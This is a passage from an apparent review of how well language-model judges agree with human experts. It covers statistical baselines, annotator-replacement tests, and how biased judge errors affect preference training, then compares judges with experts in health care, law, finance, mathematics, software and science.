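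### The expert baseline

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without an expert baseline, which is the rate at which experts agree with one another on the same items. If two cardiologists agree on 70% of pairs, a judge that agrees with each of them on 70% does about as well as a third cardiologist might. *DeepSurvey* (2026), a project on automated literature surveys, reports an average kappa of 0.65 between its judge and human experts and 0.70 between pairs of experts. A kappa of 0.65 would look poor against the human baseline of 0.80 used in *Judge's Verdict* (2025). *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares each judge with all ten pairings of its five annotators, which is better than using one average because it also shows how much agreement varies between pairs of people.

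A judge that always votes with the majority of human raters will agree with them more often than they agree with one another. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three raters who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so human agreement is 33%, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters, or 67%. This may partly explain why GPT-4 agreed with the raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time.

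A judge can match one expert but not a panel, or the other way round. Counting a verdict as correct if it matches at least one expert is very lenient, because when a panel splits on a two-way choice, either verdict counts as correct.

Comparing a judge with the majority vote of a panel of experts can also make the judge look better than it is. Suppose each expert picks the better of two answers 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The majority of three is right about 90% of the time, because the other two usually outvote an expert who makes a mistake. A judge that is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, agrees with a single expert on 68% of pairs and with the majority on 74%. Comparing that 74% with the 68% agreement between experts would make the judge look better than an expert, although they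 are equally accurate. The fair comparison is with a fourth expert, who would also match the majority on 74% of pairs. Using an expert from the panel would be unfair to the judge, because her own vote helps form the majority and she would match it on 84% of pairs.

On MT-Bench, individual raters matched the majority in 81% of first-turn comparisons with ties included, and GPT-4 matched it in 67%. This gap is much wider than the one in the headline figures, though the raters' score is probably inflated because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority.

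### A test for replacing annotators

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for comparing a model with a panel of human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three pharmacists have labelled 100 pairs. The test sets the first pharmacist aside and, for each pair, compares how many of the other two agree with her and how many agree with the judge. The judge gets a point if it matches at least as many as she does. She gets a point if she matches at least as many as the judge, so both score when they do equally well. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of pairs on which the judge scores and $\rho^h$ the share on which the pharmacist does. The judge beats her if the data show, with statistical significance, that

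$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The researcher repeats this for the other two pharmacists and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the judge being cheaper than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. In their data, nearly every model failed with a margin below 0.05 and nearly every model passed with one above 0.3. Experts get the widest margin because they cost the most and are usually the most reliable, so a judge can fall further short of medical experts than of crowdworkers sorting restaurant reviews. Calderon and colleagues list the harm mistakes could do among the reasons for choosing a different value, and a developer should probably use a smaller margin in a dangerous field.

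They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench data, although GPT-4o did at least as well as the annotator it was compared with on 77% of items. That dataset had 120 items with about two labels each, and a good judge can easily fail a test with so few labels, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than a person. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process them passed on features of colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders, so a single result for a whole task can hide large differences between features.

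A model can also pass by giving the most common score most of the time. When rating the consistency of summaries, the human annotators gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models, passed because it gave the top score about as often. The judge that always picks A has the same problem. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to the rare scores.

In many specialist projects, only one expert is available. One suggested approach is to treat the expert's labels as correct, recruit some non-experts, and test whether the judge matches those labels better than the non-experts do. A judge that passes is a good replacement for the non-experts, but the test doesn't show that it can replace the expert.

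The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, which is rare in preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It takes three human labels per item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and checks whether the three agree much less than before. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by a tenth. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% with the best prompt for each.

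Most of the preference datasets that Omar and colleagues tried had human agreement below 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle several raters. When people agree this rarely, passing the test means little. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test only when agreement is above 0.2. They also note that a bias shared by the people and the judge affects any test based on human labels.

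### Errors that average out and errors that add up

None of these measures tells a developer which way the judge's mistakes point, and in training the direction can matter more than the number. Suppose experts prefer the better of two answers with probability $p$, and a judge reproduces their verdict but flips it at random with probability $e$. The better answer wins a label if the expert prefers it and no flip occurs, or if the expert prefers the other and a flip does occur:

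$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.3$, the better answer wins 66% of the labels, and it wins more than half whenever $e$ is below one half. The reward model learns a smaller gap between the two scores, about 0.7 instead of 2.2 under the Bradley-Terry formula, and needs several times as many labels to learn it reliably. But the reward model still ranks the answers correctly, and more labels make the ranking more certain.

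Suppose the judge makes just as many mistakes, but always by choosing a longer answer over a better, shorter one. In a set of 100 pairs, the expert prefers the longer answer in 50.

| Out of 100 pairs | Random errors | Errors that all favour length |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert | 70 | 70 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Judge picks the longer answer | 50 | 80 |
| Judge is right when the longer answer is better | 35 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
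| Judge is right when the shorter answer is better | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

Suppose two judges have the same agreement rate and the same kappa, but when the shorter answer is better, the second judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. Collecting a million labels from the second judge would not lower that error rate, so a policy trained on them would learn to write longer answers.

The reassuring half of this argument depends on strong assumptions. Every pair must have the same chance of a flip, whatever the topic, difficulty or style of the answers, and one flip must not make another more likely. The reward model must also be trained on enough similar pairs for the flips to cancel, and be flexible enough to learn the pattern that remains. Most importantly, $e$ must stay below one half on every kind of question. A judge that errs on 10% of ordinary health questions and 60% of questions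 about drug interactions could have an excellent overall agreement rate and still train the policy to recommend ibuprofen to patients on warfarin.

Real judges don't meet these assumptions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often judges from different companies erred on the same RewardBench pairs and found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models. It estimates that six such judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. The pairs that several judges get wrong presumably have something in common, which a reward model may learn.

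A judge can also be consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always repeated their verdicts when they saw the same items again, yet both strongly favoured answers in one position, which won about 69% of the time for Qwen. A developer can easily make this error harmless by randomising the order of the answers, which turns it into something close to random flips. Randomising the order doesn't do the same for a bias towards length or a confident tone, because these are part of the answer itself. Length may not be the main problem in current judges, since Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict, but the same arithmetic applies to any feature that a judge overrates.

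Benchmark scores can be a poor guide to training results. Lee and colleagues found that their more accurate reward models produced no better policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. A better benchmark may help, since Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate highly with downstream performance. RewardBench 2 has subsets for areas including factuality, mathematics and safety, but none devoted to medicine or law.

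## Comparisons of judges with experts, field by field

Most of the evidence on judges in specialist fields comes from studies in which professionals and a judge rate the same answers.

### GPT-4 against dietitians and psychologists

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of GPT-4 with experts in dietetics and mental health. They wrote 25 prompts in each field, on subjects such as food allergies, anxiety and bipolar disorder, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo each answered every prompt. Ten registered dietitians, with an average of 9.6 years of experience, and ten clinical psychologists, with an average of 15.2, picked the better answer to each prompt in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers. The experts and GPT-4 also answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which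 answer was more accurate, and explained their choices.

GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on 64% of overall preferences and with the psychologists on 60%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. When the researchers told GPT-4 to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist, its agreement rose to 68% with the dietitians and 64% with the psychologists. The paper's abstract gives only these higher figures.

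With 25 prompts, each prompt counts for four percentage points, so the gain from the expert persona is one extra match in each field, which could easily be chance. The shortfall against the expert baseline is also uncertain. Sixteen matches out of 25 are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 45% to 80%, which includes the dietitians' 75%.

In a follow-up, ten lay people per field chose between the same answers. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, or 76% with the expert persona. Szymanski and colleagues report that the difference between lay users and experts is statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but they don't state what they counted. All their overall agreement rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that they reduced each group's ten votes to one verdict per prompt. In dietetics, GPT-4 would then have matched the experts on 16 of 25 prompts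 and the lay users on 20. A chi-squared test on those counts gives p ≈ 0.2, and the same test for mental health gives p ≈ 0.12.

Counting all 250 choices in each group would give a p-value below 0.0001 for the ordinary prompt. But those choices aren't independent, because ten people compared each pair of answers and GPT-4 gave only one verdict per pair. Even with 250 choices, the persona result in dietetics (68% for experts, 76% for lay users) gives a p-value of only about 0.05, although the paper claims the stronger significance for it too. GPT-4 may well agree more with lay users than with experts, but 25 prompts per field are too few to establish this.

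The narrower questions fell into five categories.

| Agreement with experts | Dietetics | Dietetics, expert persona | Mental health | Mental health, expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

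With two questions per prompt, each field has 50 questions, or about ten per category, so one verdict changes a figure in this table by about ten percentage points. The persona's largest effect, the fall from 70% to 40% on clarity in mental health, amounts to about three verdicts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that conflicting diet advice in the training data may explain the lower accuracy figure in dietetics, but the difference between 56% and 80% is also just two or three verdicts.

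The written explanations are more useful. Experts looked for errors and possible harm. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it told the person what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. A dietitian objected that an answer for someone with diabetes did not stress the dangers of the ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often overlooked such faults, and its explanations tended to repeat details from the prompt or the answers.

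GPT-4 and the experts both praised clarity, but GPT-4 usually treated the more detailed answer as clearer. Experts wanted plain language and good organisation, and many preferred the shorter answer. One psychologist worried that too much information could alarm a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. But the experts didn't always favour brevity, and one dietitian chose an answer because it taught the client more. GPT-4 and the experts agreed more readily that an answer should refer people to a professional. GPT-4 explained each choice only after making it, so its explanations may not describe what determined the choice.

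### Health care in 2026

Researchers have since published many more comparisons in health care. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered 134. Their searches ended in January and February 2026, and the two sets of studies probably overlap.

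The smaller review found that agreement fell as tasks became less structured, from 0.82–0.93 on structured documentation to 0.64–0.79 on semi-structured assessments and 0.47–0.71 on complex reasoning. These ranges mix different measures, so the order of the three groups is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them. For example, the 0.47 is an intraclass correlation, which measures how closely raters' numerical scores match, while the 0.71 appears to be an F1 score.

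Physicians also disagree with one another on complex reasoning. In MedHELM, a collection of medical tests, the intraclass correlation was 0.47 between a panel of language models and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, model judges likewise agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with one another. On these tasks, a judge may stand in for a physician about as well as another physician would. This is a modest achievement, because when physicians disagree this much, one physician's verdict is weak evidence of which answer is better.

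Results on summaries of medical records are mixed. Li, Li and colleagues describe a study that broke accounts of hospital stays into 13,290 claims and found 89% agreement between the judge and experts on whether the claims were factual. In another study, judges of clinical summaries did poorly at detecting redundancy, incoherence and invented facts. Some of their scores tracked expert opinion less closely than those from BERTScore, an older automatic measure of text similarity. A judge seems to do better when it checks one claim against a record than when it rates a whole summary.

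Across 13 studies in the larger review, raw agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. A panel of four models had the highest agreement, 96%, on multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. GPT-5.2 had the lowest, 66%, on a task with four possible labels for the relation between two biomedical terms. Chance agreement is usually lower with four labels than with two, so 66% may be a better result on this task than it would be on a two-label task. On mental health counselling, agreement was 73%.

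A high average can also hide a weakness. In the review, the kappa between Claude Opus 4.6 and human annotators checking medical concepts was 0.78, but it was only 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered. In another study, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority only 51%.

Many of the underlying studies did little to check their judges. In the set of 49, 13 had no human validation, and the other 36 had a median of three human validators. Of the 49, 36 did not test for bias. Only three used the judge's scores to train a model, so nearly all this evidence concerns evaluation.

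A model judge and an expert can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could spot medical answers that left out something important. They used two datasets, one of 540 answers to questions that clinicians had written about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and one of 1,281 conversations from HealthBench. The judges were GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenBioLLM 70B, which has extra biomedical training.

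The main measure was AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, where random guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.56 on the clinicians' questions and 0.66 on HealthBench, and OpenBioLLM did no better than the general-purpose Llama. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Worked examples made the judges flag more answers but didn't make them better at distinguishing complete answers from incomplete ones.

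When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same omission in 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one case, a pregnant woman had asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on her abdomen, while the judge listed as missing any advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. When the reasons differ like this, the judge's preference label is correct only by chance. If one answer had the clinician's warning and another had the judge's advice, the judge would pick the wrong one.

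Language models also did some of the measuring. GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges, sorted the pairs of explanations into the three groups, guided by examples that two of the researchers had labelled. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 produced the reference labels by deciding whether each answer met the physicians' criteria. The labels on the clinicians' own questions came directly from clinicians, and the judges did worse on those questions. It is also hard to say how low 24.6% is without knowing how often two clinicians would name the same omission.

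### Law

In law, language model judges do best when the grading rules determine the mark. Akarajaradwong and Lertprasertphakorn (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave 15 Thai bar exam answers to three examiners trained by the Bar Council and to 26 language models. Each rater also received the question, the official grading regulation and a reference answer. All 29 raters gave similar marks on ten of the answers.

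The other five exam answers reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive citation of a statute, and the regulation has no rule for marking that omission. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The models agreed with the first two. A developer who picked the judge that best matched this panel would get one that is lenient about missing citations, and its high agreement rate would not show that a trained examiner considered those answers nearly worthless.

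*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) had language models judge whether a piece of legal reasoning covered each issue in a case. Two lawyers who did the same task agreed closely with each other. Agreement with the lawyers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.62 to 0.74 for GPT and Gemini models, 0.53 for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and 0.20 for the 4-billion version. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more lenient than the lawyers and gave credit for legal concepts that were similar to the right one but different. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to produce legal reasoning that is plausible but wrong.

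*AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of appeal judgments, compared a language-model judge with four legal experts on 50 cases. Rank correlations ranged from 0.45 for consistency with the facts to 0.77 for consistency with the verdict. The paper calls its kappa of 0.452 on a categorical prediction substantial, but by the usual convention it is moderate. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared open models with one expert on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement was mostly no better than fair, but with 30 documents the confidence intervals were too wide to support a conclusion.

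*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports the least favorable result for model judges. Several language models sat a written exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, and GPT-4o marked their papers using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave every paper between 85 and 90 points. The human examining committee marked GPT-4.1 and Bielik, a weaker model, 29 points apart. GPT-4o still gave Bielik the lowest mark, so its errors might do less harm to a training method that uses only the order of the answers than to one that uses the scores. The test covered only a handful of exam papers and used a judge from 2024.

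Pooling judges may improve their agreement with experts. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, cites a study of German exam scripts in which three models together agreed with expert marks better than the best of them did alone. The gain was up to 0.15 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences in marks more than small ones. Achieving it required giving the models the full grading material.

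### Finance

Some of the best results for judges come from finance. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three financial analysts, each with about ten years of experience, with a panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both groups decided whether research reports met particular criteria, on 4,052 items. *ICBCBench* (2026) compared judges with experts on financial reports, using 15 samples. *FinTrace* (2026) had six annotators, working in pairs, score how well models used tools in long financial tasks. *FrontierFinance* (2026) had graders and a lead expert mark models' work on realistic financial assignments, and compared a judge's scores with the experts' grades.

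| Study | Measure | Judge with humans | Humans with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FinResearchBench II* | Agreement rate | 84.8% | 81.1% |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| *ICBCBench* | Pairwise agreement | 72.9% | 71.1% |
| *FinTrace*, final answers | Weighted kappa | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| *FrontierFinance*, judge with rubric | Pearson correlation | 0.63 | 0.99 |

*FinResearchBench II* deserves the most weight, because it used experienced professionals, recent models and a large sample. The three models agreed with an individual analyst slightly more often than two analysts agreed with each other. The models' majority vote matched the analysts' majority vote on 90.4% of items. But the items were narrow questions, each about a single criterion, and a judge that answers those well may still choose badly between two whole reports.

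The judge's advantage in *ICBCBench* is less than two points on 15 samples, so it shows at most that the judge was in the same range as the experts. *FinTrace* compared its judge with the average of two annotators, which probably explains part of that judge's lead.

How well a judge compares with experts depends partly on how much the experts agree with each other. In *FrontierFinance*, human graders using a detailed rubric agreed almost perfectly. The judge's correlation with expert grades was 0.63 with the same rubric and 0.20 without it. *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025) asked five experts to rate answers about financial reports on qualities such as relevance and clarity. Their ratings often differed, in some cases by more than chance would produce, so a poor judge could agree with the experts as well as they agreed with each other.

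*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) also reports good results. Three finance professionals checked a tenth of the items in each of 21 tasks, and kappa for four judges ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. *Fund2Persona* (2026) used 15 raters, but only five were finance professionals, and the other ten just had some experience of investing. The raters agreed with the judge 78.7% of the time on which of two pieces of personalised financial advice was better, and 52.7% of the time on which of several market commentaries was best, against 20% by chance. Both figures combine the choices of the professionals and the other raters.

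### Mathematical proof

Experts agree much more easily on whether a proof is correct than on how many marks it deserves. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders judged whether proofs by language models were correct and labelled fewer than 3% of them uncertain. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two expert graders independently scored 65 answers and gave the same mark to only 21 (32.3%). They then discussed the rest to produce a reference grade. A judge that doesn't match an expert's exact mark on such answers may be no less reliable than a second expert.

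The highest figures for a judge come from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Human experts and an automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, scored 840 solutions by 14 models to problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The correlation between the experts' and the grader's average scores for each model was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. This shows that the grader can rank models, but averages can hide errors in individual grades. If the grader gives one solution two points too many and another two points too few, the model's average is still correct. Preference training uses the individual grades, so both errors would affect it. The paper recommends human verification of individual grades.

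*RefGrader* (2025) compared language models' grades for individual competition proofs with human grades. The models listed the errors in a proof and then scored it from 0 to 7, all in one pass. Their scores correlated somewhat with the human scores but predicted them poorly.

*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a language model with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. On the quality of solutions, the two groups of assistants agreed with each other 86.67% of the time. The model agreed with the graduates 67.33% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.67%. The gap was wider on parts of a problem that depended on earlier parts. On one such part, the assistants agreed with each other 93.33% of the time, while the model agreed with them 33.3%.

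When two assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. When the model disagreed with the assistants, it had often found the error but treated it as more serious than they did. It also required students to spell out more of their reasoning, and it sometimes marked them down for taking a different route from the instructor's solution. A judge that penalizes different routes would discourage a policy from finding new proofs. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training spend over 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs, and explicitly told them to give full credit for a valid proof by another route.

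A judge can also accept false statements too readily. *GTBench* (2026) tested models on graph theory, the mathematics of networks, and had two experts and a judge grade the long proofs. For answers that models gave directly, kappa was 0.57 between the experts and 0.48 and 0.50 between the judge and each expert. For answers with step-by-step reasoning, it was 0.52 between the experts and 0.64 and 0.55 between the judge and each expert. By this measure, the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Their scores were closest for GPT-5, whose direct answers received 82% from the judge and 81% from the experts. But on one topic, the experts attributed most of the errors to false statements, whereas the judge attributed them to the wrong choice of algorithm. The paper interprets this as a sign that the judge has trouble detecting subtle mistakes in definitions.

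### Software

Developers can often test code by running it, so the case for a judge is strongest for qualities that tests do not cover. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a judge decided whether software projects broke explicit requirements. It agreed with the majority of expert annotators on 85.2% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.71, and its scores for qualities such as readability correlated strongly with theirs.

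*FLOWSTEP* (2026) found a larger gap on a more specialised task, judging short scripts that automate steps in a software project. On 350 samples, the best judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.70 (Krippendorff's alpha), about 0.12 below the agreement between humans. The judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1. Judging all the samples cost between $0.07 and $1.41, whereas labelling them by hand took several of the researchers. The paper suggests using a judge for a first pass and people for calibration and disputed cases.

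Many of a judge's errors are on cases that experts also disagree about. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared a judge with human raters on 115 patches meant to fix faults in programs. The raters were unanimous on 81 patches and settled the rest by discussion. The judge disagreed with their consensus on 25 patches, many of which the raters had also found difficult. Nine of the 25 disagreements were about whether to accept changes that went beyond the fault in question, which is partly a matter of policy.

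Older results are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, cites one study in which GPT-4 agreed with people on answers to software questions more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), eight models judged whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions were correct, and even the best, GPT-4-turbo, was often wrong. A model that matches people's preferences between answers can therefore still be a poor substitute for running the code.

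### Science

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with five experts on ten pairs of AI-generated research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with 68% of the experts' individual verdicts, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. The confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes 58%, so the study doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 agrees with experts more often than another expert does. It does suggest that GPT-5.5 isn't an outlier among experts on a task they find hard.

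The comparison in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* also favours the judges. Five domain experts relabelled a sample of decisions by GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1 without seeing the models' verdicts. The decisions, such as whether a proposed scientific law was valid or whether it matched a published formula, had fairly definite answers. On all three types of decision, agreement between judge and expert fell within the range found between pairs of experts. But for reviews of the scientific literature, *LitReview Arena* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges often failed to match the experts' consensus.

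Experts in a field may also lack expertise in a report's specific topic. A biologist may know little more than a lay reader about another branch of biology, and would then have to judge a report on it by its style. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) tried to avoid this by having five experts each write five questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and then compare the reports that answered them, which yielded 75 comparisons. Experts matched this closely to the questions provide a more demanding test of a judge, but they can label only a narrow range of questions.

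GPT-5.5 is the newest judge named in any of these comparisons, and it judged only ten pairs. No study in any of the six fields compares the flagship models of autumn 2026 with experts. Newer judges probably know more than the GPT-4 that was compared with dietitians, since the best of them far outscored GPT-4o in Norman and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench. A current model might well notice the bad diet advice that GPT-4 missed. The JudgeBench results don't show whether it would also prefer the shorter answer that a psychologist would give an anxious patient.

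## Why judges and experts disagree

A language model judge may reject the answer an expert prefers because the model lacks a fact the expert knows, or because it is swayed by a feature the expert ignores, such as length. One wrong verdict seldom shows which is the cause. Researchers separate the two causes by giving the judge the missing fact to see whether its verdicts improve, or by changing an answer's style but not its content to see whether the verdict changes.

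### When grading is easier than answering

Grading an answer is easier than producing it when the answer contains what is needed to check it. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a judge can check many steps of a proof it could not have found. In fields where answers can't be checked this way, a developer can put a correct answer to the same question, called a reference answer, in the judge's prompt. If the reference answer gives a lease expense of $7,875, the judge only has to check whether the policy's figure matches.

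A judge can detect an omission, such as a missing warning, only by working out what the answer should have contained, which is most of the work of answering. A plausible false claim, such as the ibuprofen advice, is just as hard to catch because it contains no contradiction or arithmetic error.

Guidelines also change. American paediatricians once advised parents of babies at high risk of allergy to withhold peanuts until age three, but US guidance now recommends introducing them in the first year. A judge trained mostly on older texts could mark the current advice as dangerous.

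*JudgeBench* includes a direct comparison of grading with answering. It uses questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. For each of these, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers come from the same model and have much the same style, so the judge can tell them apart by little except correctness.

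GPT-4o solved 59% of the mathematics problems and picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. It was better at solving coding problems (74%) than at judging answers to them (60%), as were the other three models in the comparison. On knowledge questions, GPT-4o scored 49% at answering and 51% at judging, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61% and 62%.

The knowledge result is worse than it looks, because judging should have been much easier than answering the original questions. The judge chose between two answers, while the original questions had up to ten options. The scoring offsets some of that advantage, since the judge had to pick the right answer whichever one came first, and guessing at random each time would score 25%. Still, seeing the correct answer seems to have helped these models very little when they didn't already know it.

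### *No Free Labels*

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with experts. Financial professionals wrote 80 two-part conversations (160 questions) and a full reference answer to each question. One conversation covers the accounting treatment of short leases, then the effect of a particular telephone lease on a set of accounts. Each question and its answer took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench.

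Six models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions. Three annotators checked each answer against the reference, and the same financial professionals marked the finance answers. They marked an answer incorrect if any part of it was wrong. GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions right, and Llama 3.3 70B got 46%. The annotators were unanimous on only 54% of the answers. The researchers dropped the 14% on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, so the judges were tested on the easier cases.

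Five of the models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, and if a judge changed its choice when the order of the answers changed, its verdict counted as a tie. The table shows the judges' agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, separately for questions the judge had itself answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

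| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
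| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did much worse on questions it couldn't answer. Giving GPT-4o a human reference answer raised its kappa on these questions from 0.30 to 0.83, so most of the difficulty came from not knowing the answer rather than from the questions being harder for anyone to grade. The effect was larger when GPT-4o marked one answer at a time: kappa rose from 0.16 to 0.81.

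A small judge with a reference can also outperform a large judge that has none. On the questions each model had failed, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with a human reference, twice what GPT-4o scored without one.

Developers often tell a judge to solve the problem before grading. The table suggests that this helps when the judge's solution is right and tends to hurt when it is wrong. On *JudgeBench*, such a prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 51% to 57%.

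Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges faulty references. Some were correct references edited to have a wrong final answer in the same style, and others came from different questions. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, kappa across the five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with a human one, 0.50 with an unrelated one and 0.21 with a wrong one. Judges given a wrong reference mostly marked correct answers wrong, although a judge occasionally noticed the error and overruled the reference.

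Reference answers are sometimes wrong. MT-Bench supplies answers written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these 40 answers were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

Experts don't have to write every reference themselves. Using GPT-4o's answers as references, after people had confirmed that they were correct, gave a kappa of 0.61, and its margin of error overlaps with that of 0.69. The same reference can also be used to judge every answer the policy generates for a question, so a project that draws eight answers to each question, as *ProMedical* did, would need only an eighth as many references as expert verdicts.

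### What a reference leaves to the judge

A good reference can also remove the need for expert human raters. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, supplied an official answer and the relevant legal documents. Two of the researchers, who did not need specialised legal training, graded GPT-4o's answers and agreed closely with each other. The judge agreed with the human verdicts on 88.3% of answers. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents, reports 92.7% agreement between Qwen3-32B and people who worked from a reference answer.

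In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge wrongly rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, but wrongly accepted only 3% of those they rejected. Some of the answers the judge rejected agreed with the facts but were less specific than the reference answer. A policy trained on those verdicts might learn to pad its answers with detail in case the reference answer includes it.

A reference answer can show a judge that a detail is missing, but not how much the omission matters. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), annotators and judges graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the right answer in its prompt, gave the same grade as the annotator only 68.7% of the time. Treating "correct" and "incomplete" as the same grade raised agreement to 83.9%, so about half the disagreements were over whether a missing detail made an answer incomplete.

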